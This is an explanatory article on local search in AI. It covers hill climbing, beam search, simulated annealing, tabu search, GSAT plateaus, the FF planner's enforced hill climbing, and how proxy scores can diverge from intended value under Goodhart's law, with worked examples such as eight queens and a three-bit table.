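# Local optima and measured scores in AI search over plans and configurations

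## Search, local optima and measured scores

Many AI systems search for an answer. They generate candidates, compute a numerical score for each, and return the highest-scoring one they have found. Such programs lay out computer chips, schedule factories, translate sentences and play chess. In some tasks, each candidate is a *configuration*, a complete solution such as a board position, a chip layout or a finished program. In others, it is a *plan*, a sequence of steps that the program can build piece by piece, evaluating the partial plan as it goes.

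The *measured score*, also called the proxy, is the number the program is built to increase. Designers choose it because a machine can compute it. They care about the *intended value*, which is how good a candidate is by their own standard, but often no formula captures it. For instance, a translation program may search for the sentence that a statistical model rates most probable, while its users want an accurate translation.

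A search program can stop at a local optimum, a candidate that scores better than those near it but not best overall. It can also find a candidate that has an excellent score but isn't what anyone wanted. Nearly all the known fixes for the first problem make the program search more extensively, which can lead to the second.

### Climbing from neighbour to neighbour

Listing every candidate is rarely possible. A string of N bits has 2^N settings, and N items have N! orderings. Local search instead keeps one complete configuration and changes it a little at a time. The designer chooses which changes are permitted, and this determines the *neighbourhood*, the set of configurations reachable from the current one in a single permitted change. *Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Verel and colleagues, 2014) uses the two most basic choices. For bit strings, a permitted change flips one bit, so each string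 has N neighbours. For orderings, it swaps two items, so each ordering has N(N − 1)/2 neighbours.

The simplest local search is *hill climbing*:

1. Start from some configuration, often a random one.
2. Compute the measured score of every neighbour.
3. If the best neighbour scores higher than the current configuration, move there and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and return the current configuration.

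This is the steepest form, since it evaluates the whole neighbourhood before it moves. A form that needs less computation draws neighbours at random and accepts the first improvement. Textbooks differ over step 4. artint.info's *Local Search*, part of an online AI textbook, uses "hill climbing" for a procedure that always moves to the best neighbour, even if it is worse than the current configuration, and that can therefore alternate between two configurations forever. The procedures in lecture slides from Northern Arizona University and in *Local Optima Networks* stop as soon as no neighbour scores higher.

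Such a climb ends at a *local optimum*, a configuration that no neighbour beats, though a better one may exist further away. In symbols, s* is a local optimum if f(s) ≤ f(s*) for every neighbour s, where f is the measured score. The global optimum, the best configuration overall, also satisfies this condition, so comparing neighbours cannot show which kind the search has reached. The textbook at artint.info points out that when the score counts violated constraints and zero means solved, a user whose search halts above zero cannot tell whether it missed a solution or none exists.

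Because the inequality is not strict, a configuration can tie with a neighbour and still be a local optimum. A *plateau* is a connected set of configurations that all have the same score. Indiana University South Bend's lecture notes *Local Search* distinguish a shoulder, a plateau with an uphill edge, from a flat, whose edges go downhill. A hill climber that accepts only strict improvements can stop on either one, although on a shoulder a few sideways steps would have led to a higher score. *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* (2011) therefore counts a plateau as a local optimum only if every configuration on it is one.

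The *basin of attraction* of a local optimum is the set of starting configurations from which the climber reaches it. Ochoa and colleagues measured basins on NK landscapes, which are artificial scoring rules for strings of N bits where each bit's contribution depends on K other bits. At K = 0 the bits do not interact and there is a single peak. At K = N − 1 the scores are completely random, and the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1). With N = 18 and 30 random instances at each setting, the average number of local optima rose from 43 at K = 2 to about 13,800 at K = 17. Higher peaks tended to have larger basins (the rank correlation stayed above 0.8 at every K), which helps the climber, but the share of starting points that led to the highest peak shrank roughly exponentially as K rose. The standard remedies for getting stuck on lower peaks are random restarts and simulated annealing,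 which sometimes accepts a worse neighbour.

### Building a plan step by step

A plan allows a different approach, since the program can score a beginning before it has an end. *Beam search* works like this:

1. Begin with a list that holds only the empty plan.
2. Extend every plan on the list by every possible next step.
3. Score the extended plans, keep the K best and discard the rest. K is the beam width.
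4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plans are complete, then return the best one.

Beam search with a width of K = 1 is greedy search, which commits to whichever step looks best at the moment. With no limit on K, it discards nothing and explores the whole tree of plans, level by level. Beam search is attractive because a plan of n steps with b choices at each has b^n versions, and a beam of width K examines only about nKb partial plans.

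Stanford CS221's lecture notes on *beam search* give a small example in which greedy search misses the best solution. An object sits at position 0, 1 or 2 at each of three moments, and a noisy sensor reads 0, then 2, then 2. The program has to guess the object's track. Each guessed position earns a factor of 2 if it matches the reading, 1 if it is one place off and 0 if it is two places off. Each move between moments earns a factor of 2 for staying put, 1 for shifting one place and 0 for shifting two. A track's score is the product of all these factors. Greedy search first puts the object at 0, because that position earns a factor of 2 and position 1 earns only 1. No track that starts at 0 can score more than 4. The best track is 1, 2, 2, which scores 8, but greedy search has already discarded its first step. A beam of width 3 keeps that step and finds the track.

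Beam search fails by discarding the start of a good plan. It never compares a finished plan with slightly altered versions of it, so whether the returned plan is a local optimum under some neighbourhood doesn't explain why the search missed a better one. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) explains that the highest-scoring text sequence may need a locally poor choice early on, which a later choice more than makes up for. A narrow beam drops the sequence before it reaches that later choice. Widening the beam helps, but no fixed width guarantees the best plan.

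The name "beam search" causes confusion because *local beam search* works on complete configurations. Slides from UMBC describe it as starting with k random configurations, generating all their neighbours, and keeping the k best. This amounts to running k linked hill climbers. If one climber has several excellent neighbours and another has none, the next round may place both near the first. Slides from the University of Minnesota contrast this with k separate restarts, which give a poor region as much attention as a good one. artint.info's *Population-Based Methods* calls this procedure "beam search", whereas research on translation and language models uses that name for the search over partial plans. Local optima can trap local beam search because it moves between neighbours, whereas beam search over partial plans uses a pruning rule instead of a neighbourhood.

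### Search error and score error

A search can return a poor answer because of an error in the search or in the score. A *search error* occurs when the search fails to find the option with the highest measured score. A *score error* occurs when the measured score ranks one option above another that has more intended value. Translation researchers call this a model error because their score comes from a statistical model.

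Search errors and scoring errors need different fixes, and a simple comparison can often tell them apart. Suppose the program returns A, and somebody produces B, which is better. If B also has the higher measured score, the search missed it, and a more thorough search may help. If B has the lower score, the score ranks the two options wrongly, and more searching will not make the program return B. Counting search errors over a whole test set is harder, because one has to know the highest possible score for each input. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote an exact search for translation models for this purpose. It is too slow for everyday translation, but it is guaranteed to find the best-scoring sentence. They count a search error whenever the ordinary decoder, the program that picks the output sentence, returns a sentence with a lower score.

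A single error in the score may not matter much if the search never comes near it, but a search for high scores favours the places where the score is too high. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made his remark in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the familiar wording to Strathern, who generalised Goodhart's remark.

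Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the law's mechanisms into four kinds. In the regressional kind, the measured score equals the intended value plus random noise, so picking a high score means picking partly for lucky noise. The winner's value tends to fall short of its score, but is still better on average than that of a random pick. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between score and value no longer holds, as when wind speed exceeds what an instrument can register. The causal kind arises when somebody acts on the measure and breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades. The adversarial kind needs a second party with goals of its own. Their example is the possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant regard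 the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. For a program that searches over fixed options, though, the extremal kind is the greater concern, because regressional noise only makes extra search less rewarding, while a change in the relation between score and value can make it harmful.

### Explicit search and learned policies

Hill climbing and beam search are both forms of *explicit search*, in which a procedure generates options, scores them and picks by score at the time of use. A *learned policy* is a trained network that outputs an action or an answer directly, without an outside procedure comparing scored options. Training is itself a search over possible networks, in the sense that it adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise a measured score or lower an error on a set of training cases. But that search ends before the network is used on the task at hand.

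Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, in all realistic conditions, a finished network does not maximise the score on which it trained. They call the belief that it does the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and they split the shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best policy. Estimation error arises because the training cases are a finite and often biased sample of the cases the network will meet. For example, a vision model that has learned to associate foliage with insects may fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. Optimisation error arises because the training procedure stops before it reaches the best available network, which amounts to a search error during training.

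Maier and colleagues write each of the three parts as a loss, or zero at best. That is too strict for the optimisation part. Engineers often stop training early on purpose, because the last gains on the training cases can come from fitting chance features of the sample, and a network stopped early may do better on new cases. Maier and colleagues do establish that nobody should expect a trained network to maximise its score exactly. Experiments are needed to find out how far a given network falls short, and whether it acts on unfamiliar cases as if it were pursuing the score.

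### Three bits

In an example small enough to check by hand, the configurations are the eight strings of three bits, and a permitted change flips one bit. The measured score equals the intended value everywhere except at 111, where the score is 8 and the value is 1.

| String | Measured score | Intended value | One-flip climb ends at | Climb with up to two flips ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 5 | 5 | 000 | 111 |
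| 001 | 3 | 3 | 111 | 111 |
| 010 | 3 | 3 | 111 | 111 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 000 | 111 |
| 011 | 6 | 6 | 111 | 111 |
| 101 | 4 | 4 | 111 | 111 |
| 110 | 4 | 4 | 111 | 111 |
| 111 | 8 | 1 | 111 | 111 |

The steepest one-flip climber stops immediately at 000, which scores 5, because all three neighbours score 3. From 100, its best neighbour is 000, so it moves there and stops. From 001 or 010, it moves to 011, which scores 6, and then to 111. From 011, 101 or 110, it moves directly to 111. There are therefore two local optima, 000 with a basin of two strings and 111 with a basin of six. The formula for random landscapes also predicts two optima, 2^3/4. The basins depend on the steepest rule. A climber that accepted the first improvement it found could move from 001 to 000 and stay there.

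If the climber can flip one or two bits at a time, it can move from 000 to 011 and then to 111. From 100 it reaches 111 directly. All eight starts now end at 111, which eliminates the search errors.

If each start is equally likely, a random pick with no climbing has an average measured score of 36/8 = 4.5. One-flip climbing raises the average to (2 × 5 + 6 × 8)/8 = 7.25, and the wider neighbourhood raises it to 8, the maximum. The average intended value falls over the same three procedures, from 29/8 = 3.625 to (2 × 5 + 6 × 1)/8 = 2, and then to 1. In one-flip climbing, the two climbs that get stuck at a local optimum end with an intended value of 5, while the other six end with 1. The best string by intended value is 011, worth 6. The one-flip climbs from 001 and 010 both reach it, but they move on because each further step raises the measured score.

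The climber got stuck at 000 because of both the score and the moves it could make. With the same scores, 000 is a local optimum under one flip but not under two. According to *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017), a local optimum for one neighbourhood is usually not one for another, and a family of methods uses this fact by switching to a different kind of move whenever the current kind offers no improvement. *Exact and Metaheuristic Approaches for the Production Leveling Problem* (2020) uses a version that returns to the first kind of move after each success. A global optimum such as 111 is a local optimum for every neighbourhood, so no choice of moves will make a climber leave it.

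Wider neighbourhoods take longer to examine. An 18-bit string has 18 other strings within one flip and 171 within two. If any number of flips is allowed, it has 262,143, and the climber is simply checking every string. The three-bit example makes the two-flip climber look better than it would on longer strings, because its neighbourhood contains six of the seven other strings.

The fall in intended value is a separate matter. Score and value agree perfectly on the seven strings other than 111, so a designer who had checked only those would have had good reason to trust the score, but the search goes to 111. This is an extremal Goodhart effect, in which the relationship between score and value changes between a score of 6 and a score of 8. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and target in a reference sample does not establish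 that maximising the proxy will maximise the target.

Better search can also raise the intended value. If 111 were worth 7, the average intended value would rise from 4.375 for a random pick to 6.5 for one-flip climbing and 7 for two-flip climbing. If 111 were worth 4, the averages would be 4, 4.25 and 4, so one-flip climbing would help and two-flip climbing would undo the gain. This pattern is *overoptimisation*, pushing the measured score up past the point where the intended value starts to fall. In all three versions of the example, the gap between score and value widens as the search improves, which agrees with the summary of earlier research in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026). But the gap can widen while the value rises, so a widening gap does not show that the value is falling.

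Sources disagree about how often the fall happens in practice. Maier and colleagues hold that under strong optimisation, score and value moving in opposite directions is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a more reserved claim, that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. The three-bit table gives limited support to the reserved claim, because changing a single entry changes the direction. The table also shows why the turning point is hard to find in advance. Finding it requires the intended values of the highest-scoring configurations, which often nobody has examined before a strong search has run.

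## Eight queens and satisfiability: hill climbing that stops too early

The eight-queens puzzle is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two attack each other, which means no two can share a row, column or diagonal. Programs usually put one queen in each column and move it only within that column. A configuration is then a choice of one of eight rows for each queen, which gives 8^8 = 16,777,216 boards. Only 92 of them are solutions, so random guessing would take about 182,000 guesses on average.

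A permitted change moves one queen to another square in its column. Each of the eight queens has seven other squares, so every board has 56 neighbours. The measured score is the number of pairs of queens that attack each other, and lower is better. It runs from 0 to 28, and a pair counts even if a third queen stands between the two. In *Beyond Classical Search* (Gonzalez, 2016), the hill climber picks at random when several neighbours tie for the lowest score.

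A board is a solution only when the number of attacking pairs is zero, and every other board is equally useless to somebody who wants a solution. The number therefore never ranks a worse board above a better one, and every failure in this puzzle is a search error. It can still guide the search poorly, because a board with a single attacking pair may need several queens to move before it is solved.

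### Restarts and sideways moves

A random board has just under eight attacking pairs on average (3.5 along rows and 4.375 along diagonals). *Local search algorithms* (Lathrop, 2018) shows an unusually bad board with 17, which the best single moves reduce to 12. It also shows a board with only one attacking pair where each of the 56 moves adds attacking pairs, so hill climbing stops there without reaching a solution.

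From random starting boards, steepest hill climbing solves the eight-queens puzzle 14% of the time and gets stuck 86% of the time. It is quick either way, taking about 4 steps when it succeeds and 3 when it gets stuck. These standard figures appear in Weld's 2019 lecture slides for the University of Washington, which draw partly on slides by Stuart Russell. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University also give the 86% figure.

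Since a failed climb takes so little time, the obvious remedy is to restart from a new random board. If each climb succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n climbs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.14, this is 36% for three climbs, 74% for nine and 99% for 33. The expected number of climbs needed for a success is 1/p, or about 7. On average, about 6.1 climbs fail at 3 steps each and the last succeeds in 4, for an expected total of 6.1 × 3 + 4, or roughly 22 steps.

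The other simple remedy is to allow *sideways moves*. When no neighbour has a lower cost, the climber may move to one with the same cost, because the plateau may have a way down elsewhere. These moves need a limit, since on a plateau with no way down the search would never end. With a limit of 100 sideways moves, the success rate for eight queens rises from 14% to 94%. Successful runs take 21 steps on average and failed runs 64. Since the average for failed runs is below 100, some of them must end well before the limit, at boards with no neighbour of equal cost.

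A program that allows sideways moves will occasionally need a restart too. The expected number of failures before a success is 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064, so the expected total is 0.064 × 64 + 21, which is about 25 steps.

| | No sideways moves | Up to 100 sideways moves |
|---|---|---|
| Share of climbs that succeed | 14% | 94% |
| Steps per success | 4 | 21 |
| Steps per failure | 3 | 64 |
| Expected climbs until solved | 7.1 | 1.06 |
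| Expected steps until solved | 22 | 25 |
| Boards scored until solved | about 1,600 | about 1,400 |

The two methods swap order in the last row because a stuck climber has to score all 56 neighbours once more to detect that it is stuck, and the version without sideways moves does this about six times. Sideways moves make a single climb far more reliable, but they hardly reduce the total work needed to solve the puzzle. Both methods score fewer than one board in 10,000.

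Larger boards are not necessarily harder. According to the Simon Fraser slides, moving queens to reduce conflicts almost always solves the puzzle nearly instantly, even with a million queens on a million-by-million board. How often a climber gets stuck depends on how the solutions and traps are distributed among the configurations, and the number of configurations predicts it poorly.

### Accepting worse positions

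On Lathrop's board with one attacking pair, sideways moves do not help, because every neighbour is strictly worse. Restarting works, but it discards the climb's progress. *Simulated annealing* instead lets the search move to worse configurations, often at first, then less and less. Researchers at IBM proposed it in 1983 for laying out computer chips. The name comes from metallurgy, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into a low-energy state.

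The procedure picks one neighbour at random instead of examining all of them. If the neighbour is no worse than the current configuration, the search moves there. If it is worse by an amount d, the search moves there with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a number called the temperature. artint.info works out the chance of acceptance at several temperatures, given here as percentages:

| Temperature T | Worse by 1 | Worse by 2 | Worse by 3 |
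|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.0006% |

At T = 10 the search is close to a random walk, and at T = 0.25 it is close to plain hill climbing. A common schedule starts at 10 and multiplies the temperature by 0.99 after every step, which brings it down to about 0.07 after 500 steps. By then a move that adds one attacking pair has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted.

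Lathrop illustrates why this works with seven positions in a row, whose values are 42, 41, 45, 44, 48, 47 and 51. This time higher is better. A hill climber that starts at 42 stops immediately, because its only neighbour is 41. With T = 1, annealing accepts that loss 37% of the time, and from 41 it can go on to 45. From 45, the step forward to 44 loses one point and the step back to 41 loses four, so the search is about 20 times as likely to go forward. Once at 44 or 41, it is equally likely to continue or turn round, so a search at 45 reaches 48 before it falls back to 42 about 95% of the time.

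Annealing readily crosses dips in the score only if they are shallow compared with the temperature. If each dip lowered the score by four points, annealing at T = 1 would accept it only 1.8% of the time. The designer would need a higher temperature, which would also make the search more likely to lose its gains. Designers usually don't know in advance how deep the dips are, and artint.info calls choosing a schedule an art.

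Annealing provably finds the global optimum with probability approaching 1 if the temperature falls slowly enough. Lathrop rightly calls this a very weak claim, since random guessing has the same property on any finite set of configurations. The required cooling can be so slow that the guarantee has no practical use. The case for annealing rests on how it performs in practice, which Lathrop describes as often very good but usually very slow.

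*Tabu search* uses memory to get out of local optima. It moves to the best permitted neighbour, even if that neighbour is worse, and does not undo recent changes. In the version at artint.info, a variable that has changed in the last t steps may not change again. On the stuck queens board, the search would accept a board with two or more attacking pairs and then leave the moved queen in place for t steps, so it could not go straight back. Weld's slides describe a version that instead stores recent configurations, in a list with a suggested length of about 100. Storing changes takes less memory than storing configurations, but it can rule out a good configuration that the search has never visited. Many programs therefore make an exception for any move that leads to the best score so far.

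The best remedy depends on the landscape. artint.info compares two kinds. The first has a few broad valleys, and a restart soon lands in the deepest one. The second has a broad slope covered in small jagged dents. Restarts do badly there because each new search gets caught in the nearest dent, but a few random steps are enough to get out. With thousands of variables, nobody can see which kind of landscape a problem has, so practitioners mostly try several methods.

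### Plateaus in satisfiability problems

Researchers have mapped where local search gets stuck on satisfiability problems. Such a problem has variables, each true or false, and a list of *clauses* that must all hold. In 3-SAT, each clause states a value for each of three variables and requires at least one of them to match, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The cost is the number of unsatisfied clauses, so a cost of zero again means the problem is solved.

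Selman, Levesque and Mitchell published a local search for this problem, GSAT, in 1992. It works as follows:

1. Give every variable a random value.
2. If all clauses hold, stop and return the assignment.
3. Otherwise, find the flips of a single variable that leave the fewest clauses unsatisfied, and make one of them at random.
4. Go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of flips. When the flips run out, start again from step 1, up to a fixed number of tries.

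GSAT can move sideways because step 3 does not require an improvement, and step 4 adds restarts. According to the Simon Fraser slides, GSAT easily beat all earlier algorithms when it appeared, and it showed that some of them had looked good only because people had tested them on easy problems. Later methods improved on GSAT by a large margin.

A random assignment violates each clause with probability 1/8, so a problem with 430 clauses starts with about 54 unsatisfied. GSAT reduces this to a handful within a couple of hundred flips, then spends most of its time on sideways moves, which leave the number of unsatisfied clauses unchanged. In *When Gravity Fails*, Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz (1997) asked whether the search had reached plateaus with no way down or was failing to find ways down that existed.

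They generated random problems with 100 variables and between 380 and 460 clauses, 1,000 problems for each number of clauses, and used an exhaustive method to make sure each had a solution. They ran GSAT until it reached an assignment with a chosen number of unsatisfied clauses, which they call the *level*. From there a second program listed every assignment on the same plateau and checked whether any was an *exit*, meaning that it had a neighbour with fewer unsatisfied clauses.

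At level 1, with a single clause left to satisfy, about 85% of the plateaus had no exit, whatever the number of clauses. This proportion fell at higher levels, farther from a solution. In the problems with 380 clauses, it was 60% at level 2, and some plateaus still had no exit at level 5. Frank and colleagues also varied the size of the problems from 25 to 175 variables, with 4.3 clauses per variable. At every level, the larger problems had a higher proportion of plateaus without exits.

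Plateaus seem easier to escape in eight queens than in 3-SAT. Sideways moves cut the failure rate in eight queens from 86% to 6%, rescuing about 93% of the climbs that would otherwise get stuck, so most of the plateaus that stop a plain climber must have a way down. A typical level-1 plateau in 3-SAT has no way down, so GSAT can move sideways indefinitely without improving. Even if GSAT steps off the plateau, it normally goes straight back, because every assignment on the plateau is better than every assignment around it.

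The traps were small and shallow. In the problems with 430 clauses, the median level-1 plateau without an exit contained 48 assignments, although 35 of about 900 contained more than 1,000. Plateaus with exits were typically 10 to 30 times as large. In a separate set of 1,000 smaller problems, the search could usually escape from a trap by accepting one more unsatisfied clause. That helps explain why GSAT improves so much when it occasionally flips a variable at random. But most ways out of a trap lead back in, and a systematic search for a good one sometimes had to examine tens of thousands of assignments.

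These figures come from random problems and describe only the plateaus that GSAT reaches, which may not be typical of all plateaus. When Frank and colleagues built problems from loosely connected clusters of variables, they found fewer traps among the problems with many clauses, but larger plateaus with proportionally fewer exits. For those problems, they expect a restart or a large jump to work better than trying to detect traps.

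### The worst case

In both puzzles a climber that accepts only improvements gets stuck quickly because the cost is a small whole number. An eight-queens climb can have at most 28 improving steps, and a satisfiability problem with m clauses allows at most m. The limit can be much higher if the clauses have different weights and the cost is the total weight of the unsatisfied ones. With weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, 50 clauses allow more than 10^15 different costs, and a climber could in principle pass through a vast number of them.

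Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class PLS, for "polynomial local search", in the 1980s to study this difficulty. A problem belongs to PLS if a computer can quickly produce a starting configuration, compute the score of any configuration, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every problem in PLS has a local optimum, since there are finitely many configurations and a climber that always improves never revisits one. The theory concerns how long it takes to find a local optimum.

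The hardest problems in the class are *PLS-complete*. A fast method for finding local optima in any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PLS, and nobody has found one. Weighted satisfiability with single flips is PLS-complete. For some instances and starting points, every sequence of improving flips to a local optimum is exponentially long, so choosing among the flips more cleverly would not help. The completeness result applies more broadly, to any method of finding a local optimum, including methods that do not climb.

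So hill climbing may not reach even a local optimum in a reasonable time, a failure that never appears in eight queens. Finding the global optimum is a separate difficulty. Gonzalez notes that hard problems may have exponentially many local optima, but that a few restarts often find a reasonably good one. Both statements can be true because a worst-case result needs only some bad instances, and the problems people want to solve may not be among them.

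### Why the remedies suit a correct score

All these methods use more computation to find configurations with fewer conflicts. A program can also store the best configuration it has found, so moving through worse ones does not harm the final answer. In eight queens and satisfiability, the only drawback of extra search is the time it takes. The program can also stop as soon as it reaches zero conflicts, because that configuration is a solution and counting the conflicts proves it.

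Both advantages depend on the score. Suppose a programmer forgot to count diagonal attacks. Every board with the queens in eight different rows would then have a cost of zero, but only 92 of these 8! = 40,320 boards are solutions. Hill climbing would almost never get stuck, because whenever two queens share a row, another row is empty, and moving one of them there lowers the cost. Judged by its own cost, the program would look much better than the correct one, which fails 86% of the time, yet it would return a wrong board in nearly every run. Restarts would not correct this, because the program restarts only when it gets stuck at a cost above zero.

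## Automated planning: when the estimated distance to the goal misleads

In eight queens, the cost that guides the search also shows whether the puzzle is solved. An automated planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. It uses an estimate of the remaining distance to guide the search and a separate test to check whether the goal holds.

A planning problem describes a state as a set of facts. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the planner can use it, and *effects*, which are facts that it adds or deletes. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, gives a small transport problem with three kinds of action:

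| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from X to Y | vehicle at X | vehicle at Y | vehicle at X |
| Load parcel at X | vehicle at X, parcel at X | parcel in vehicle | parcel at X |
| Unload parcel at X | vehicle at X, parcel in vehicle | parcel at X | parcel in vehicle |

The vehicle and parcel 1 start at location L1, and parcel 2 starts at L2. The goal is to swap the parcels. The shortest plan has six steps: load parcel 1, move to L2, unload it, load parcel 2, move back to L1 and unload it.

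A *heuristic* is a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. The *delete-ignoring heuristic* is the number of steps needed in a simplified problem where actions never delete anything. In that problem, a vehicle that moves from L1 to L2 is also still at L1, so it never has to drive back, and five steps are enough. Every real plan also works in the simplified problem, so the shortest simplified plan is never longer than the shortest real one. If the simplified problem has no solution, neither does the real one.

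Finding the shortest simplified plan is itself NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) presents a planner, FF, that finds a reasonably short one instead. FF starts from the facts that hold now, adds every fact the available actions could add, and repeats this until all the goal facts have appeared. Then it works backwards, choosing an action for each goal fact and further actions for their preconditions. Because actions in the simplified problem delete nothing, these choices cannot conflict, and FF never has to revise one. It uses the number of chosen actions as its estimate.

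This estimate can be too high as well as too low. Suppose n parcels and n vehicles are at the same place, and all the parcels have the same destination. One vehicle could carry them all, giving a simplified plan of 2n + 1 steps, but FF may choose a different vehicle for each parcel and count 3n steps.

### Enforced hill climbing

Along the six-step transport plan, the real distance to the goal falls by one at every step, from 6 to 0. The delete-ignoring estimate runs 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It stays at 4 when the loaded vehicle moves to L2, because the simplified plan then needs a move back to L1. The only other action available before that move is to unload parcel 1, which raises the estimate to 5. A hill climber that accepts only improvements would therefore stop after loading the parcel.

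FF uses *enforced hill climbing*, which replaces the single step with a small exhaustive search:

1. Start from the initial state with an empty plan.
2. Examine all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on, until one has a strictly lower estimate than the current state.
3. Add the steps that lead there to the plan, and make that state the current one. If no reachable state has a lower estimate, report failure.
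4. Go back to step 2 until the estimate is zero.

In the transport problem, once the vehicle is loaded, FF finds no state with a lower estimate one step away, but it finds one with an estimate of 3 after two steps. It adds both steps to the plan and continues until it finds a six-step solution.

The number of states to examine can grow exponentially with the distance to the next improvement, so the method depends on that distance being short. In Logistics, a standard set of problems about moving packages by truck and aeroplane, Hoffmann and Nebel found that the next improvement was usually one step away, sometimes two and very rarely three, whatever the size of the problem. FF also limits its search to actions that add a fact its simplified plan needs next. In one scheduling problem, it examined 637 states with a total of 523,030 successors, of which only 7,663 came from actions that passed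 this filter.

Enforced hill climbing slows down on a plateau, but it fails if it enters a *dead end*, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes a family of test problems called Spanner, in which an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up single-use spanners on the way, and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate at the far end.

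Suppose there are two nuts at the gate, and the agent is one step away, carrying one spanner and standing beside a second. It needs both, because each spanner can tighten only one nut. In the simplified problem a spanner never wears out, so one is enough, and the estimate is 3 (walk to the gate, tighten, tighten). Picking up the second spanner leaves the estimate at 3, while walking to the gate lowers it to 2, so enforced hill climbing selects the walk. At the gate, the agent tightens one nut and uses up its only spanner. Now even the simplified problem has no solution, but the agent cannot go back, and FF reports failure.

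This cannot happen in a problem without dead ends, provided that FF considers every action in step 2. The goal is then always reachable from the current state, so in the worst case the exhaustive search continues until it reaches the goal, whose estimate of zero is lower than any other. But checking in advance whether a problem has dead ends is in general as hard as planning itself.

Hoffmann and Nebel tried randomising the climb and restarting it after a failure, but found no test problem where a restart did significantly better than the previous attempt. Each restart in eight queens gets a new board, but a planner must always start from the given state, where the estimate is still misleading. FF therefore switches to *greedy best-first search* when enforced hill climbing fails. This method keeps every state it has generated in a queue and always expands the one with the lowest estimate.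 In the corridor, it would eventually go back to the state where the agent picks up the second spanner.

The switch made FF's running times erratic at the 2000 planning competition, where it was the most successful fully automatic planner. In Freecell, a solitaire card game, enforced hill climbing either finished quickly or ran out of legal moves, in which case FF started again with the slower method. FF was still the only planner there to solve full-sized games, and it solved four out of five of them.

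### Which planning problems have traps

FF's designers had tuned it on several of the standard test problems, so its success might have been due more to those problems than to its method. In 2005, Hoffmann studied what the test problems had in common. His study covered 30 *domains*, each a family of problems that share the same actions, and used the exact length of the shortest simplified plan as the estimated distance to the goal.

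Hoffmann adapted the plateaus and exits that Frank and colleagues had used for satisfiability, with the estimate in place of the number of unsatisfied clauses. A local minimum is a plateau from which the search cannot reach an exit without first accepting a higher estimate. The *exit distance* is the number of steps to the nearest exit at the same level, including any steps that go uphill. The domains fall into four groups:

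| Landscape | Domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exit distance has a fixed limit, however large the problem | 12 | Logistics (1 step), Tireworld (6), Dining Philosophers (31) |
| No local minima, but plateaus can be arbitrarily wide | 5 | Towers of Hanoi, Grid |
| Exits from local minima can be arbitrarily far away | 7 | Blocksworld with a robot arm, Rovers |
| Dead ends where the estimate is still finite | 6 | Freecell, Mystery, Airport |

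Thirteen of the domains, the five in the second row and eight of those in the first, have no local minima. In the first group, enforced hill climbing with the exact estimate runs in time that grows only polynomially with problem size, because no search in step 2 has to go deeper than a fixed number of steps.

These results are proofs, and many of them rest on one argument. It assumes that the first action of some shortest real plan also begins a shortest simplified plan. If the rest of the simplified plan still works after the planner carries out that action, the estimate falls. If the action has deleted something the rest needs, an action that undoes the deletion can replace it in the simplified plan, and the estimate stays the same. Every state therefore has a path to the goal on which the estimate never rises, which rules out local minima. The vehicle's move to L2 is an example of the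 second case, as the move back replaces the move out.

The argument fails when the simplified plan takes a shortcut that is impossible in reality. In Blocksworld, a robot arm stacks blocks. Suppose block B is on block A, the arm is holding block C, and the goal is to have B on the table with C on top of it. The real plan takes five steps, and the arm has to put C down first. The simplified plan takes three steps. The arm stacks C on B, picks up B from underneath C, and puts B on the table. Putting C down raises the estimate from 3 to 4. Stacking C on B leaves it at 3, but the arm can then only pick C up again.

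Escaping the local minimum can take arbitrarily many steps if the stack to dismantle is tall enough. A version of Blocksworld without the arm, where one action moves a block directly to its new place, has no local minima, and FF is much faster on it. As with the one-flip and two-flip climbers, whether the search gets stuck depends partly on which moves the designer has defined.

FF's estimate only approximates the exact one, so Hoffmann also tested it on randomly generated problems from 20 of the domains. He took 100 random walks in each problem and checked whether the estimate could fall steadily from the end of each walk to the goal. It nearly always could in 11 of the 13 domains where the exact estimate has no local minima. Of 230 groups of problems, 220 had no exceptions, and the worst had 5%. The other two domains were Grid, where up to 62% of the sampled states had no path to the goal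 along which the estimate fell steadily, and Towers of Hanoi, where none of the sampled states in the larger problems had one.

The classification predicts FF's speed well for easy domains. FF excels in all but one of the 12 domains in the first group, the exception being Dining Philosophers. The classification is less reliable for hard domains, because the proofs describe the worst problem in a domain. FF did well on the competition problems in Airport, Assembly and Rovers, which included hardly any of the worst cases.

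### Beam search and the cost of a plan

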